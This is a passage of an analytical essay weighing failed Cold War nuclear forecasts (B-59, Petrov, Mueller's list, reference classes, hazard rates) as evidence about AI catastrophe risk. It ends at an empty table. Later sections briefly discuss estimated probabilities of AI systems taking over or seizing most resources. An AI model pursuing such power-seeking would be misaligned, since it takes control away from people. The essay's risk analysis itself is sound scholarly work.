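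In Orlov's account, the submarine was underwater and had been through about four hours of explosions when an unusually strong one convinced the crew that they were finished. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow by radio. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting that war might already have begun. Then he calmed down, consulted the boat's deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

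Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. According to his account, as reported by the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky climbed the conning tower that night, met searchlights and low-flying aircraft, and thought he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

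The two versions may describe separate moments, or one moment that people remembered differently. Ketov was not on B-59, and Orlov did not see what happened on the tower. Two other officers from the boat later supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but they had not been on the tower either.

Arkhipov was there, and he spoke about it in public only once, in a 1997 talk that appears in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He recalled more than 300 cannon shells fired past the boat and a light so strong that Savitsky, the captain, "physically could not give any orders". He said Savitsky might have dived by instinct, and then nobody on board would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at the submarine or past it. He did not mention an order to prepare a nuclear torpedo, or his own part in stopping one. The National Security Archive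 treats the talk as implicit confirmation of the story, but that is a generous reading, because Arkhipov described only what might have happened. His silence isn't good evidence against the story either, because he gave the talk to defend the navy against a newspaper article about the incident and so had a strong reason to leave the torpedo out.

Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, gives other reasons for caution. At the time, Orlov was the story's only source, and he was speaking some forty years after the event. Drent also thought that Russian submariners' memoirs of the crisis contained some tall tales, including one about American Tracker aircraft firing machine guns into the submarine's wake. Trackers did not carry machine guns.

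Historians also disagree about what Savitsky knew and what he had authority to do. Washington had told Moscow which signals it would use to order submarines to the surface. Drent says Savitsky received this information by radio, while the surviving commanders told the National Security Archive that it never reached them. If Savitsky did receive it, it is harder to understand how he could have mistaken the charges for an attack. According to one Russian account, only the defence minister could order the torpedo fired. The Archive reports spoken instructions to fire if an American attack holed the hull. Lewis and colleagues say that on B-59 three senior officers had to agree.

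A captain who orders a torpedo prepared may not even mean to fire it. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar scene on another of the submarines, B-130, whose captain ordered his torpedoes readied mainly for show because he feared the political officer would report him for hesitating.

If Savitsky had fired, he would probably have destroyed several American ships, and President Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that a chain of accidents at sea could have brought on a global nuclear war. That is plausible, but war would have taken several more steps, and somebody could have stopped at each one. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, left out those steps in 2002 when he said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers: Annihilation narrowly averted*.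 The evidence supports the more modest claim that an exhausted captain who thought he might be at war very probably called for a nuclear weapon, and that the people around him talked him out of it.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, already feared that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In the early hours of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the satellites used to detect American missile launches. The alarm system indicated that one missile was approaching from the United States, then four more. Chatham House has reconstructed what Petrov did next, mostly from interviews he gave years later.

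Petrov checked the readings from other satellites, which matched. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, which made him suspicious because he did not think it could be that sure under the conditions. Bad weather prevented his staff from confirming the launches by sight. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at fifty-fifty. He reported a false alarm anyway, because no radar had picked up any missiles and he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles and more than one base. He also had a feeling that the Americans would not attack like that. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' infrared sensors had caused the alarm.

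Petrov's conduct is much less in doubt than Savitsky's. The dispute is over what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. He could not launch anything himself. He reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the general staff, which would have consulted Andropov. Historians are unsure whether the alarm had also gone to the general staff automatically. If it had, officers there might have seen it whatever Petrov said.

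Soviet launch policy matters even more. Chatham House believes that the policy was to launch under attack, not on warning. If so, the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing, and there would have been no explosions because no missiles were coming. A confirmed alarm might still have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to receive a launch order. That would have been dangerous in such a tense month, but far short of war. Chatham House's statement that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation" is hard to reconcile with what it reports about Soviet policy.

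### Luck or robustness

Sceptics can read the same incidents as evidence that the safeguards worked. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 supposed nuclear crises and 12 technical failures and judged that none had come very close to nuclear war. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were careful and responsible.

Lewis and colleagues agree with him that people behaved prudently, but disagree about whether anyone should have counted on it. If almost any trained officer would have doubted an attack by five missiles, Petrov's good sense was part of the system, as a pilot's skill is part of what makes flying safe. If most of his colleagues would have passed the warning on as real, the world was lucky that he was on duty. He was covering for a sick colleague that night, and had spent weeks fixing faults in the main computer. Arkhipov's presence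 was also partly chance, because the navy had spread the brigade's staff officers among the four submarines and could have put him on a different one.

One way to tell luck from robustness is to look at how each incident unfolded as well as how it ended. The engineer Martin Hellman compares the years without nuclear war to a run of coin tosses that all came up tails. If every toss landed flat immediately, the coin is probably heavily weighted towards tails. If some teetered on edge first, heads was more likely than the run alone implies. Hellman thinks the coin plainly teetered in 1962, and cites Kennedy's later estimate that the odds of war had been between one in three and even. But Kennedy's figure is itself one of the alarming estimates whose reliability is in question. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that it may have been too pessimistic.

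The number of safeguards still in place when somebody stopped the sequence would be better evidence. In 1983, at least three remained between Petrov and a launch: the warning-system headquarters, the general staff and the political leadership. On B-59, there may have been only a couple of fellow officers. On the same day as the submarine crisis, American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to escort a lost spy plane home from Soviet airspace. Each pilot was physically able to fire without anyone's agreement, so the only remaining safeguard was the pilots' discipline. Lewis and colleagues also cite that flight as a near miss.

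It would also help to know whether different people facing similar errors made the same decision. American warning centres had their own false alarms in 1979, when someone mistook a training tape for a real attack, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. Neither led to a launch. Together with Petrov's false alarm, these incidents suggest that officers on both sides were reluctant to believe computer warnings of a nuclear attack. There is no comparable set of incidents involving submarine captains under bombardment, and the Russian documents on the 1962 voyage remain secret.

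On this evidence, the handling of false alarms seems fairly robust, while avoiding war in the missile crisis seems to have depended a good deal more on luck, though these are judgements about wars that never happened. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that historians still disagree about the causes of the First World War, and questions whether anyone knows why there has been no thermonuclear war.

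If luck played a large part in 1962, the forecasters of the early 1960s were less mistaken than they seem, and the long peace is weaker evidence that people can restrain a dangerous technology. The Cold War is then less reassuring than sceptics suppose, but that doesn't show AI is dangerous. The nuclear record is a warning about AI only if the people and institutions handling AI will be no more careful or lucky. The near misses do give some reason to worry about what the public doesn't see. Soviet commanders kept the B-59 story quiet for more than thirty years, and nobody outside the Soviet leadership and armed forces heard of Petrov until the 1990s, so people who felt safe at the time were missing some of the most important evidence.

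### Warnings that change the outcome

Some people go further and credit the warnings with helping to prevent the war. Will Petillo comes close to this in a passage he wrote for *Memetic Judo #1*. He thinks the warnings were true and that global cooperation averted the war, as it did the destruction of the ozone layer. He admits he was working from memory, and he offers no evidence that the warnings caused the cooperation. The post is also inconsistent, because it calls past forecasts a weak guide when they count against AI risk but then uses Petillo's short list to help argue that people should assume the danger from AI is real.

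There is better evidence that fear of nuclear war made leaders careful. Defense Priorities, an American foreign policy think tank, argues that nuclear war is unlikely because everyone expects it to be terrible, and that using the weapons has come to seem off-limits. Lewis and colleagues report that on 27 October 1962 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, heard that the Americans planned to invade Cuba in two days, but still refused to send his nuclear bombers to their dispersal bases, where Soviet observers might have noticed them. He had remarked earlier that mobilization had sometimes caused war. But Macmillan drew that lesson from past wars, and leaders could learn to fear the bomb from Hiroshima without reading Russell. To credit the forecasters, a historian would need to show that their warnings changed what governments did. The test ban came three years after Snow called for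 one, which is consistent with his warning having had an effect but falls well short of proving it.

If the warnings helped prevent war, the absence of war is a poor measure of the forecasters' judgement. Suppose two scientists raised the alarm in 1960, one who saw the danger accurately and one who greatly exaggerated it. If governments then took precautions and no war came, the scientists' records would look identical, so nobody could use them to decide which scientist to trust about the next technology.

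This defence needs evidence, because any forecaster whose prediction failed can say that people listened to him. Only some of the nuclear forecasters could use it. Snow could, because his forecast was conditional, but a warning that helped to prevent the war would have proved Morgenthau wrong.

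## Which past forecasts get counted

Forecasts have to be selected before anyone can judge whether they were mistaken or helped to prevent what they described. Pinker's argument that forecasters lean towards alarm depends on the number of false predictions that he says Mueller has collected, which is more than seventy. Almost all of them are about terrorism, but Pinker mentions them while discussing nuclear catastrophe, so readers could easily mistake them for predictions of nuclear war.

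### Mueller's collection

*Terror predictions* (Mueller 2012) lists 69 entries dated from 1974 to 2011. Pinker almost certainly meant this collection, because it includes the examples on either side of his sentence, a diplomat's letter about al-Qaeda and a newspaper article called "Our Hair Is on Fire". He may have used a later version, or separately counted predictions that share an entry. All but four entries date from 2001 or later, and most concern al-Qaeda. The only one from the Cold War is a 1974 warning by Theodore Taylor, a former nuclear weapons designer, that stealing material and making a crude bomb was fairly easy. About ten entries mention nuclear weapons, nearly always in the hands of terrorists, and none predicts a nuclear war between states.

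In an article that January, Mueller (2012) had explained that he wanted experts to answer for their predictions, and he asked readers to send him more. He gave no rule for what belonged on the list, and the entries vary a good deal. Six are threats from al-Qaeda's leaders and spokesmen. Several are estimates of how many al-Qaeda members were already living in the United States, which are claims about the present. In one entry, from October 2001, two senators joke that Osama bin Laden will be dead by Halloween; he lived almost ten more years. Almost none are forecasts of calm. The clearest exception is from Russell Seitz, who suggested in 2004 that the September 11 attacks had depended on a surprise nobody could repeat.

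Some of the predictions on the list weren't false. According to one entry, President Clinton saw a 100 percent chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years. In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died, yet Reason magazine, describing the list, included the attack Clinton predicted among those that never came. According to another entry, the director of national intelligence told senators in February 2010 that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had made it a priority to attempt an attack within six months. Three months later a man trained by the Pakistani Taliban tried to blow up a car in Times Square.

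Mueller collects far fewer predictions about nuclear weapons, and they are in a separate work, *Atomic Obsession* (2010). It begins with those of Snow, Kahn and Morgenthau and adds several that are easier to score. A director of the CIA predicted that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China had the bomb. China tested one in 1964, and no nuclear war followed. In 1960 John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, said that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have a nuclear capability by 1964, but only five did. In 1974 a scientist expected a nuclear explosion to kill a lot of people every four or five years. If explosions came at random, once every five years on average, the chance of none by now would be about 1 in 30,000. These predictions failed more clearly than most of the famous ones, but Kennedy was predicting how many states would have the bomb, and the scientist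 was predicting single explosions, not nuclear war.

### What a searched-for example is worth

Mueller had a good reason to collect failures, because people tend to remember who foresaw a disaster but forget forecasts of disasters that never happened. In *America's Decade of Terrorism?*, the journalist Dan Gardner describes the usual bet as "heads, I win; tails, you forget we had a bet". This favours alarmists, and Mueller's list partly corrects the bias.

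Someone could also fill a page with optimistic predictions that failed. Realist Revolt's *Wrong Guesses* includes one by Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He claimed that the bomb would make war impossible, but the world has had more than a hundred wars since.

In his essay on coffee, Alexander explains why such examples are such weak evidence. He imagines someone arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. Perhaps a hundred things matter in a war, and each side is bound to be ahead on some of them. If the speaker went looking for a Russian advantage, finding one is almost no evidence about who will win. If he picked one of the hundred without knowing which side was ahead on it, and it turned out to be Russia, that is slight evidence that Russia will win.

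Suppose a town has 1,000 old flood warnings, and the mayor thinks it equally likely that 90 percent or 50 percent of them were false. A newspaper editor searches the warnings until he finds a false one, then prints it. He would have found one at either rate, so the mayor should still consider the two rates equally likely. The same would be true if he printed seventy, because there are at least 500 false warnings to find in either case.

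Then she goes down herself, pulls out one warning without looking, and finds that it was false. The chance of this was 90 percent if nine in ten warnings were false, and 50 percent if half were. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is 1.8. Her credence that nine in ten were false should rise from 50 to 64 percent. If she instead draws ten and nine are false, it should rise to about 98 percent. She can therefore learn a great deal about the rate from ten warnings drawn blind, although she can learn nothing about it from the editor's seventy.

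The surveys in Mueller's collection come closest to a random sample of forecasts, because they include people who weren't alarmed. In 2006 *Foreign Policy* magazine and a think tank asked 116 foreign policy experts how likely another attack on the scale of September 2001 was in the United States by the end of 2011. Nine percent called it certain, 70 percent thought it likely and 21 percent unlikely. Mueller calls this a 79 percent error rate, which is too harsh, since more than half of that 79 percent chose "somewhat likely". In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 arms experts, who on average put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world in the next decade at 29 percent.

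Individual experts gave higher estimates. Mueller reports that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year, which Mueller calculates as 87 percent over ten years. The correct figure is 89 percent, so Garwin's estimate implied only an 11 percent chance that the next decade would pass without such an explosion, as it did.

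These figures are Mueller's best evidence that hedged forecasts, like confident ones, run too high, but they are thin evidence. The experts all answered within six years of a terrible attack, and about much the same event, so their errors probably had a common cause. They were also thinking mainly of terrorists, so their answers show little about how well people had judged the danger from Moscow and Washington.

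### Sorting the six forecasts

Writers on AI mostly draw their Cold War examples from a few famous quotations. The table sorts the six best known by the event predicted and by what happened to the conditions attached to each prediction.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Condition or alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | A bomb used | Yes | No arms agreement (partly true) | Wrong or untested |
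| Morgenthau | General war | No | None | Wrong in practice |
| Kahn | Unspecified disaster | Vague | Uncontrolled arms race (disputed) | Wrong or untested |
| Emergency Committee | End of civilization | No | War between nuclear powers (has not happened) | Untested |
| Russell (1950) | Extinction or barbarism | Yes | World government (has not happened) | Wrong, apart from his exception |
| Schell | Extinction | Vague | Nuclear disarmament (has not happened) | Wrong so far |

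A strict test requires a forecast to be dated, unconditional and plainly false, and none of the six meets it. Russell's comes closest, and would meet it if his exception for something unforeseeable was only a figure of speech and world government was just one of the outcomes that would have made his forecast true. Morgenthau's would also meet the test if it didn't require a date.

A sceptic can fairly object that this test is too kind to the forecasters. "If war breaks out, civilization will end" stays untested until there is such a war. But "Civilization will end unless we form a world government" can already be checked, because the world has not formed one and civilization is still here. Russell and Schell made forecasts of this second kind, and so did the Emergency Committee when it said there was no solution except international control and an end to war. By this broader count, four of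 the six were wrong about something important, although only Russell had set a date. Snow and Kahn are easier to defend, since governments did take some of the steps they wanted.

Some forecasts outside the six failed more clearly, such as Russell's in 1963, which put the odds at three to one against survival. Pinker also quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who told students in 1976 that he was "completely certain" they would all be dead by the year 2000. Weizenbaum's forecast shows that a clever person can be absurdly overconfident about doom, which few people doubted, but one or two such cases can't show how common the fault is. The sceptics' opening premise, that many well-informed people confidently forecast catastrophe and were wrong, is therefore too strong. A few did, but more gave warnings that were conditional or had no date.

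Most of the Cold War forecasters predicted war or the use of a bomb, while the AI forecasts concern extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The chance that nuclear war causes extinction is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that such a war would kill everyone. Decades without a war count against high estimates of the first number but are not evidence about the second. For AI, the two numbers are the chance that someone builds a system capable of taking over and the chance that it does so once built. Companies are spending enormous sums to build very capable systems, so much of the argument is now about the second number. The nuclear forecasts are little help in estimating it because nobody has seen what a nuclear war would do, so Baldwin's failed prediction about air war is a better precedent.

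Some AI forecasts are also easier to score than the nuclear ones. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk? (2022)* gives a probability above 10 percent that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The forecast has a date and no condition, so it would pass two parts of the strict test. But its author asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and no outcome could plainly falsify a forecast of just over 10 percent.

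### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff worked out what several reference classes would each imply about AI. He wanted a prior, a starting probability to adjust in light of more specific arguments. For each class he gathered a few measurements, such as the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, and converted them where he could into a risk over fifty years. He replaced any zero with the next lowest figure, gave less weight to measurements he trusted less, and took averages. The table gives his ranges and arithmetic averages for extinction.

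| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Estimated chance of killing everyone | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
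| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's prior for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the reference classes. He also estimated that AI would come to control between 5 and 60 percent of the resources now available to people. He calls the large gap between the expected degree of AI control and the lower chance of extinction a distinctive result of the exercise. If he is right, AI could take over much of the world without killing everyone, which would still be a catastrophe if people lost control for good.

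In the row for earlier inventions, the estimate depends heavily on how someone counts them. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the raw rate is zero. To avoid concluding that extinction is impossible, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that gives 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) after *n* inventions and no extinctions. His lowest figure, 0.61 percent, corresponds to 81 separate inventions, and his highest, 6.33 percent, to about seven broad categories. Grouping the same inventions into categories makes the estimated risk about ten times higher.

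If seventy independent forecasts of nuclear doom had all failed, the same formula would give the next one about a 0.7 percent chance of coming true. If only Weizenbaum's forecast were clean enough to count, the chance would be 25 percent. Neither figure is reliable, because the formula requires separate trials that nobody has hand-picked. But the choice of which forecasts to count changes the result far more than any later argument about biases is likely to.

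Freitas-Groff calls his work rough, and it contains at least one error, since his second average for existing AI systems, 0.139 percent, is larger than the largest figure that went into it. He acknowledges the complaint that the method ends in reference class tennis, and replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that readers can at least see which class a high or low estimate depends on. People who start from what humans did to other animals, for example, should be more worried. That is a sensible use of the method, but it doesn't settle how much the Cold War forecasters' record should count, because none of his classes consists of warnings.

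### Warnings that came true

A fair class of warnings should include the accurate ones. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton warned against putting lead in petrol, and governments took half a century to begin removing it. Many people foresaw the Second World War. In a piece published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Mueller accepts that threats are sometimes underestimated, citing Hitler's Germany and pre-war Japan. He suspects that people exaggerated later threats partly because they remembered missing these.

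Mueller's terrorism list has no entries between the autumn of 1996 and October 2001, so it leaves out the warnings that American intelligence agencies gave in the summer before the September 11 attacks. Anyone who used the list to decide whether to believe terrorism warnings would miss the case where that decision mattered most. A later entry quotes an official who compares a 2007 report with the intelligence from that summer.

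Which other cases belong beside the nuclear forecasts depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Warnings of human extinction can't include any that came true, because nobody would be left to record them, so their record would be one of complete failure however good or bad the forecasters were. Warnings of a disaster that would kill millions can include both hits and misses, so they are much more useful for judging forecasters. Russell, Snow and Morgenthau belong in this second class, along with the people who foresaw war in the 1930s. Lead is harder to classify because, although Hamilton was an expert who correctly warned about a new technology, she was describing a slow poison and not the end of civilization. Some neglected dangers don't belong at all, because nobody gave a warning that could be scored. They suggest that people can worry too little, but they can't be used to measure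 how reliable warnings are.

The drawback of the wider class is that its members look less like AI catastrophe. Planners who use reference classes for building projects face the same trade-off. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management (2013)* gives the usual rule that a class must be broad enough for its statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for its members to be truly comparable. Someone with records of several hundred railways can meet both conditions, but there may be no class that meets them for a danger with no close precedent.

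### Choosing before looking

Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) divides it in two. The first problem is what the probability of an event really is when the event belongs to many classes with different rates. Hájek answers that every probability is conditional from the start. A warning has one probability of coming true given that it concerns a weapon and another given that it concerns the end of the world, and the two don't contradict each other. The second problem is which of those probabilities a person should rely on when deciding what to believe, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

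The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. When two classes give different probabilities, he thought, the only remedy is more information about cases that belong to both. For a customer who smokes and runs marathons, an insurer can collect data on other people who do both, but nobody can do the same for civilizations that have built superintelligence.

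More recently, the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed comparing reference classes the way statisticians compare models, by how well each predicts known outcomes without being too complicated. According to a University of Kent blog post, the appeal of this method is consistency, because it at least gives people a regular way to choose. But the method works only where outcomes differ. Humans have never gone extinct, so any class that predicts "never" fits the past perfectly, whatever cases it contains.

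The best rule left is to choose which forecasts to count before looking at the results. For the Cold War, a historian might take every article about nuclear war published between 1945 and 1991 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and one or two military journals. She would decide in advance what counts as a forecast and record each one with its date and conditions, including those that predicted peace. Then she would score each by the probability it gave to what happened. Because she already knows there was no nuclear war, she has to choose the journals first and use a rule that leaves her little discretion.

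Neither Mueller nor Alexander built his lists this way. Until someone makes such a count, the famous quotations should lower anyone's credence in AI catastrophe only slightly. People who argue from shorter lists can still apply part of the rule. A sceptic who counts Russell but leaves out Hamilton, or a worried researcher who does the reverse, should be able to justify the choice without mentioning how things turned out.

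## How much one quiet Cold War can show

Even a fair sample of Cold War forecasts can be scored against only one Cold War. For about forty years, two hostile states could have destroyed each other's cities but did not. How much this counts against a forecaster depends on how likely that outcome would have been if the forecaster was right.

### Forty quiet years

The calculation is simplest with a constant hazard rate, which is the probability that a disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened before. At 1 percent, each year has a 99 percent chance of passing without a nuclear war, and the chance of forty such years in a row is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67 percent. The rates below are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger.

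| Hazard rate per year | Chance of forty years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

Someone who put the annual rate of nuclear war at 1 percent in 1950 should have thought peace twice as likely as war, so the peace that followed doesn't discredit that estimate, though it does count heavily against an estimate of 10 percent. The years without nuclear war favour a rate of 1 percent over 10 percent by a likelihood ratio of about 45, but they favour 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only 1.4. They are strong evidence against a very high rate and nearly useless for telling a moderate rate from a low one.

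Snow's "certainty", without the condition he attached to it, implies a very high yearly risk. To be 99 percent sure that a bomb would go off within ten years, a person would have to put the yearly chance at about 37 percent. At that rate the chance of forty quiet years is one in a hundred million, so the record all but rules it out. But the record is very weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1 percent, which would still have been a terrible danger, since it adds up to a one-in-three chance of nuclear war over the Cold War and almost two in three over a century. Matthew Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points out that even a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up over the long term. Over a century it adds up to nearly 10 percent.

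The real danger was not constant. Suppose Kennedy was right to put the chance of war in the missile crisis at one in three, and suppose the other thirty-nine years were safe. The chance of a quiet Cold War would then be two in three, about the same as with a steady risk of 1 percent a year. We can't tell from the outcome which of these histories is right, although one would mean that crises are the whole problem and the other that the weapons are dangerous even in calm years. Kennedy's estimate doesn't settle it either, because two of his advisers thought the risk was much lower. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in a hundred, and Douglas Dillon, another member of the crisis committee, recalled that they "didn't think there was any real risk".

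### Estimates of the yearly risk

Researchers have tried to estimate the hazard rate by reasoning from the quiet years, by counting near misses and by asking people.

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent, by ruling out higher and lower rates. He argues that 10 percent is almost surely too high, because the chance of surviving the sixty years since the superpowers became able to destroy each other would then be less than one in 500. He thinks 0.1 percent seems too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war. Only the first argument uses the record of sixty years without such a war. That record is 1.7 times more probable at 0.1 percent a year than at 1 percent, so it slightly favours the figure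 he rejects. Hellman adds that most of the roughly one thousand people he has informally polled agree with him about both limits, but this only shows what people find believable. His case against the low figure therefore has to rest on near misses.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the risk of war between the United States and Russia from how often accidents and false alarms had come close to causing one, assuming that some of them could have done so. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* reports their median estimate as 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. Forty years without such a war would have been almost guaranteed at the bottom of that interval, but would have had only about a 5 percent chance at the top. The interval is wide because nobody knows how many further safeguards would have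 held.

In the 2019 Rethink Priorities post, Luisa Rodriguez combined historical frequency with expert surveys and forecasts to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war. She put it at 1.1 percent for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia, and called the figures "deceptively precise". Two of the numbers she considered are much higher than most of the others. One is a base rate of 1.4 percent, from one wartime use of nuclear weapons in seventy-four years. As she says, the United States was then the only country with the bomb and had no retaliation to fear. The other is Senator Lugar's 2005 survey, in which the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. (The average was 29 percent, so a few very high answers must have pulled it up.) Rodriguez notes that the ten years passed without an attack, but the median expert had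 thought that outcome 80 percent likely, so it is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

In the largest and more recent survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires. The experts' median was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent, while a sample of the American public said 10 percent. The paper also lists older surveys, including one from 1997 in which eleven nuclear experts gave a median 29 percent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within fifty years, and twenty-three interested non-experts gave a median of 30 percent.

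After Russia invaded Ukraine, another group of forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 percent. According to *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on their work, they thought this was about the same as the annual risk during the Cold War.

| Estimate | Event | Method | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | Elimination of higher and lower rates | 0.3 to 3% |
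| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | Combination of history, surveys and forecasts | 1.1% |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | Inadvertent US–Russia war | Frequency of near misses | 0.9% |
| Experts in 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | Survey | 0.68% |
| Forecasters in 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | Group forecast | 0.35% |
| Experts in 2024 | At least ten million deaths | Survey | About 0.25% |
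| Superforecasters in 2024 | At least ten million deaths | Survey | About 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, since many possible uses of a nuclear weapon would kill fewer than ten million people. The rest of the spread is real disagreement, and the years without nuclear war do little to resolve it. Even at an annual risk of 1.1 percent, the highest single figure in the table, the chance of forty years without a nuclear war would have been 64 percent.

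These figures help show which Cold War forecasters were too alarmed. Yearly rates of 0.35 to 1 percent give a 13 to 33 percent chance of nuclear war over forty years. Someone who had forecast that in 1950 would look sensible today, whereas Russell's 1963 odds of three to one against survival would look far too gloomy even if they had been odds of war rather than extinction. But the estimates depend partly on the peace itself. Everyone who made them knew that the Cold War had ended quietly, and Hellman used the quiet years to set his upper limit. If there had been a nuclear war in 1973, people making estimates today would surely give higher ones.

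### Seventy forecasts and one history

If one quiet Cold War is limited evidence, a long list of failed forecasts may seem to make up for it. Most of the seventy predictions Pinker relies on concern terrorism, but suppose all seventy had been about nuclear war.

Suppose seventy hotel guests each say they are 90 percent sure the old boiler will burst before they leave. Some leave in June, others in July, and the last at the end of August. The boiler survives the summer, so all seventy were wrong. If their predictions were independent, like seventy coin tosses, and every guest had judged the danger correctly, the chance of this would be 1 in 10^70. But a boiler that lasts until the end of August has also lasted through June and July. If the last guests' 90 percent was right, the chance that everyone would be wrong was 10 percent. The boiler's survival is still evidence against the guests, but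 it comes from only one boiler in one summer.

Cold War forecasts of nuclear war didn't fail independently. Peace through 1990 makes a forecast of war by 1960 and a forecast of war by 1990 both wrong. The forecasters also read the same newspapers and one another's books, so they were likely to share errors in reasoning. Seventy mistaken forecasts therefore show that an error was popular, but they are no better evidence that the world is safe than one mistaken forecast is.

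Pinker is right, though, that staggered deadlines help. Deadlines spread over four decades let a critic test the forecasters against the whole period, including the Berlin and Cuban crises and the tense early 1980s. They help most when the forecasts cover separate periods. A forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in the 1950s, and again at the start of each of the next three decades, implies that four decades without one had only a 1 in 16 chance. That record counts against her much more than a single 50 percent forecast followed by peace. Repeating the same estimate also suggests that she isn't learning, because someone unsure of the rate should lower her estimate after each decade of peace.

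A critic can use staggered deadlines this way only if the forecasts have start dates and probabilities. Most of the famous forecasts have neither, so the best available measure is still the number of years without nuclear war.

### What the peace implies for AI

The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War is relevant to AI only indirectly, through what it shows about people who raise alarms. We can calculate the size of this effect with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Every number in this calculation is made up for illustration.

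Suppose a listener thinks alarm about powerful technologies is equally likely to be sound or inflated. If it is sound, nuclear war had a 50 percent chance of happening during the Cold War, and AI catastrophe now has a 20 percent chance. If it is inflated, nuclear war had a 5 percent chance, and AI catastrophe has a 2 percent chance. Before she considers how the Cold War turned out, she gives AI catastrophe an 11 percent chance, the average of 20 and 2 percent.

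She then updates on the peace, which had a 50 percent chance if the alarm was sound and a 95 percent chance if it was inflated. She multiplies each starting credence by the matching chance, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for sound and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for inflated. The first is about 34 percent of the total, so her credence that the alarm is sound falls from 50 to 34 percent. Her credence in AI catastrophe becomes 0.34 × 20 percent + 0.66 × 2 percent, or about 8 percent.

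If a sound alarm had instead meant a 99 percent chance of nuclear war, peace would have lowered her credence that the alarm was sound to about 1 percent, and her credence in AI catastrophe to about 2 percent.

Both results assume that the people alarmed about AI share whatever made the nuclear forecasters right or wrong. If there is only an even chance that they do, her estimate should be the average of the updated figure and the original 11 percent, because a record from unrelated people would not change her estimate. In the first case, this gives about 9.6 percent instead of 8. The table repeats the calculation for several views of what sound alarm meant.

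| Chance of nuclear war if the alarm was sound | Equivalent hazard rate over forty years | AI catastrophe if the groups share the trait | AI catastrophe if there is an even chance that they do |
|---|---|---|---|
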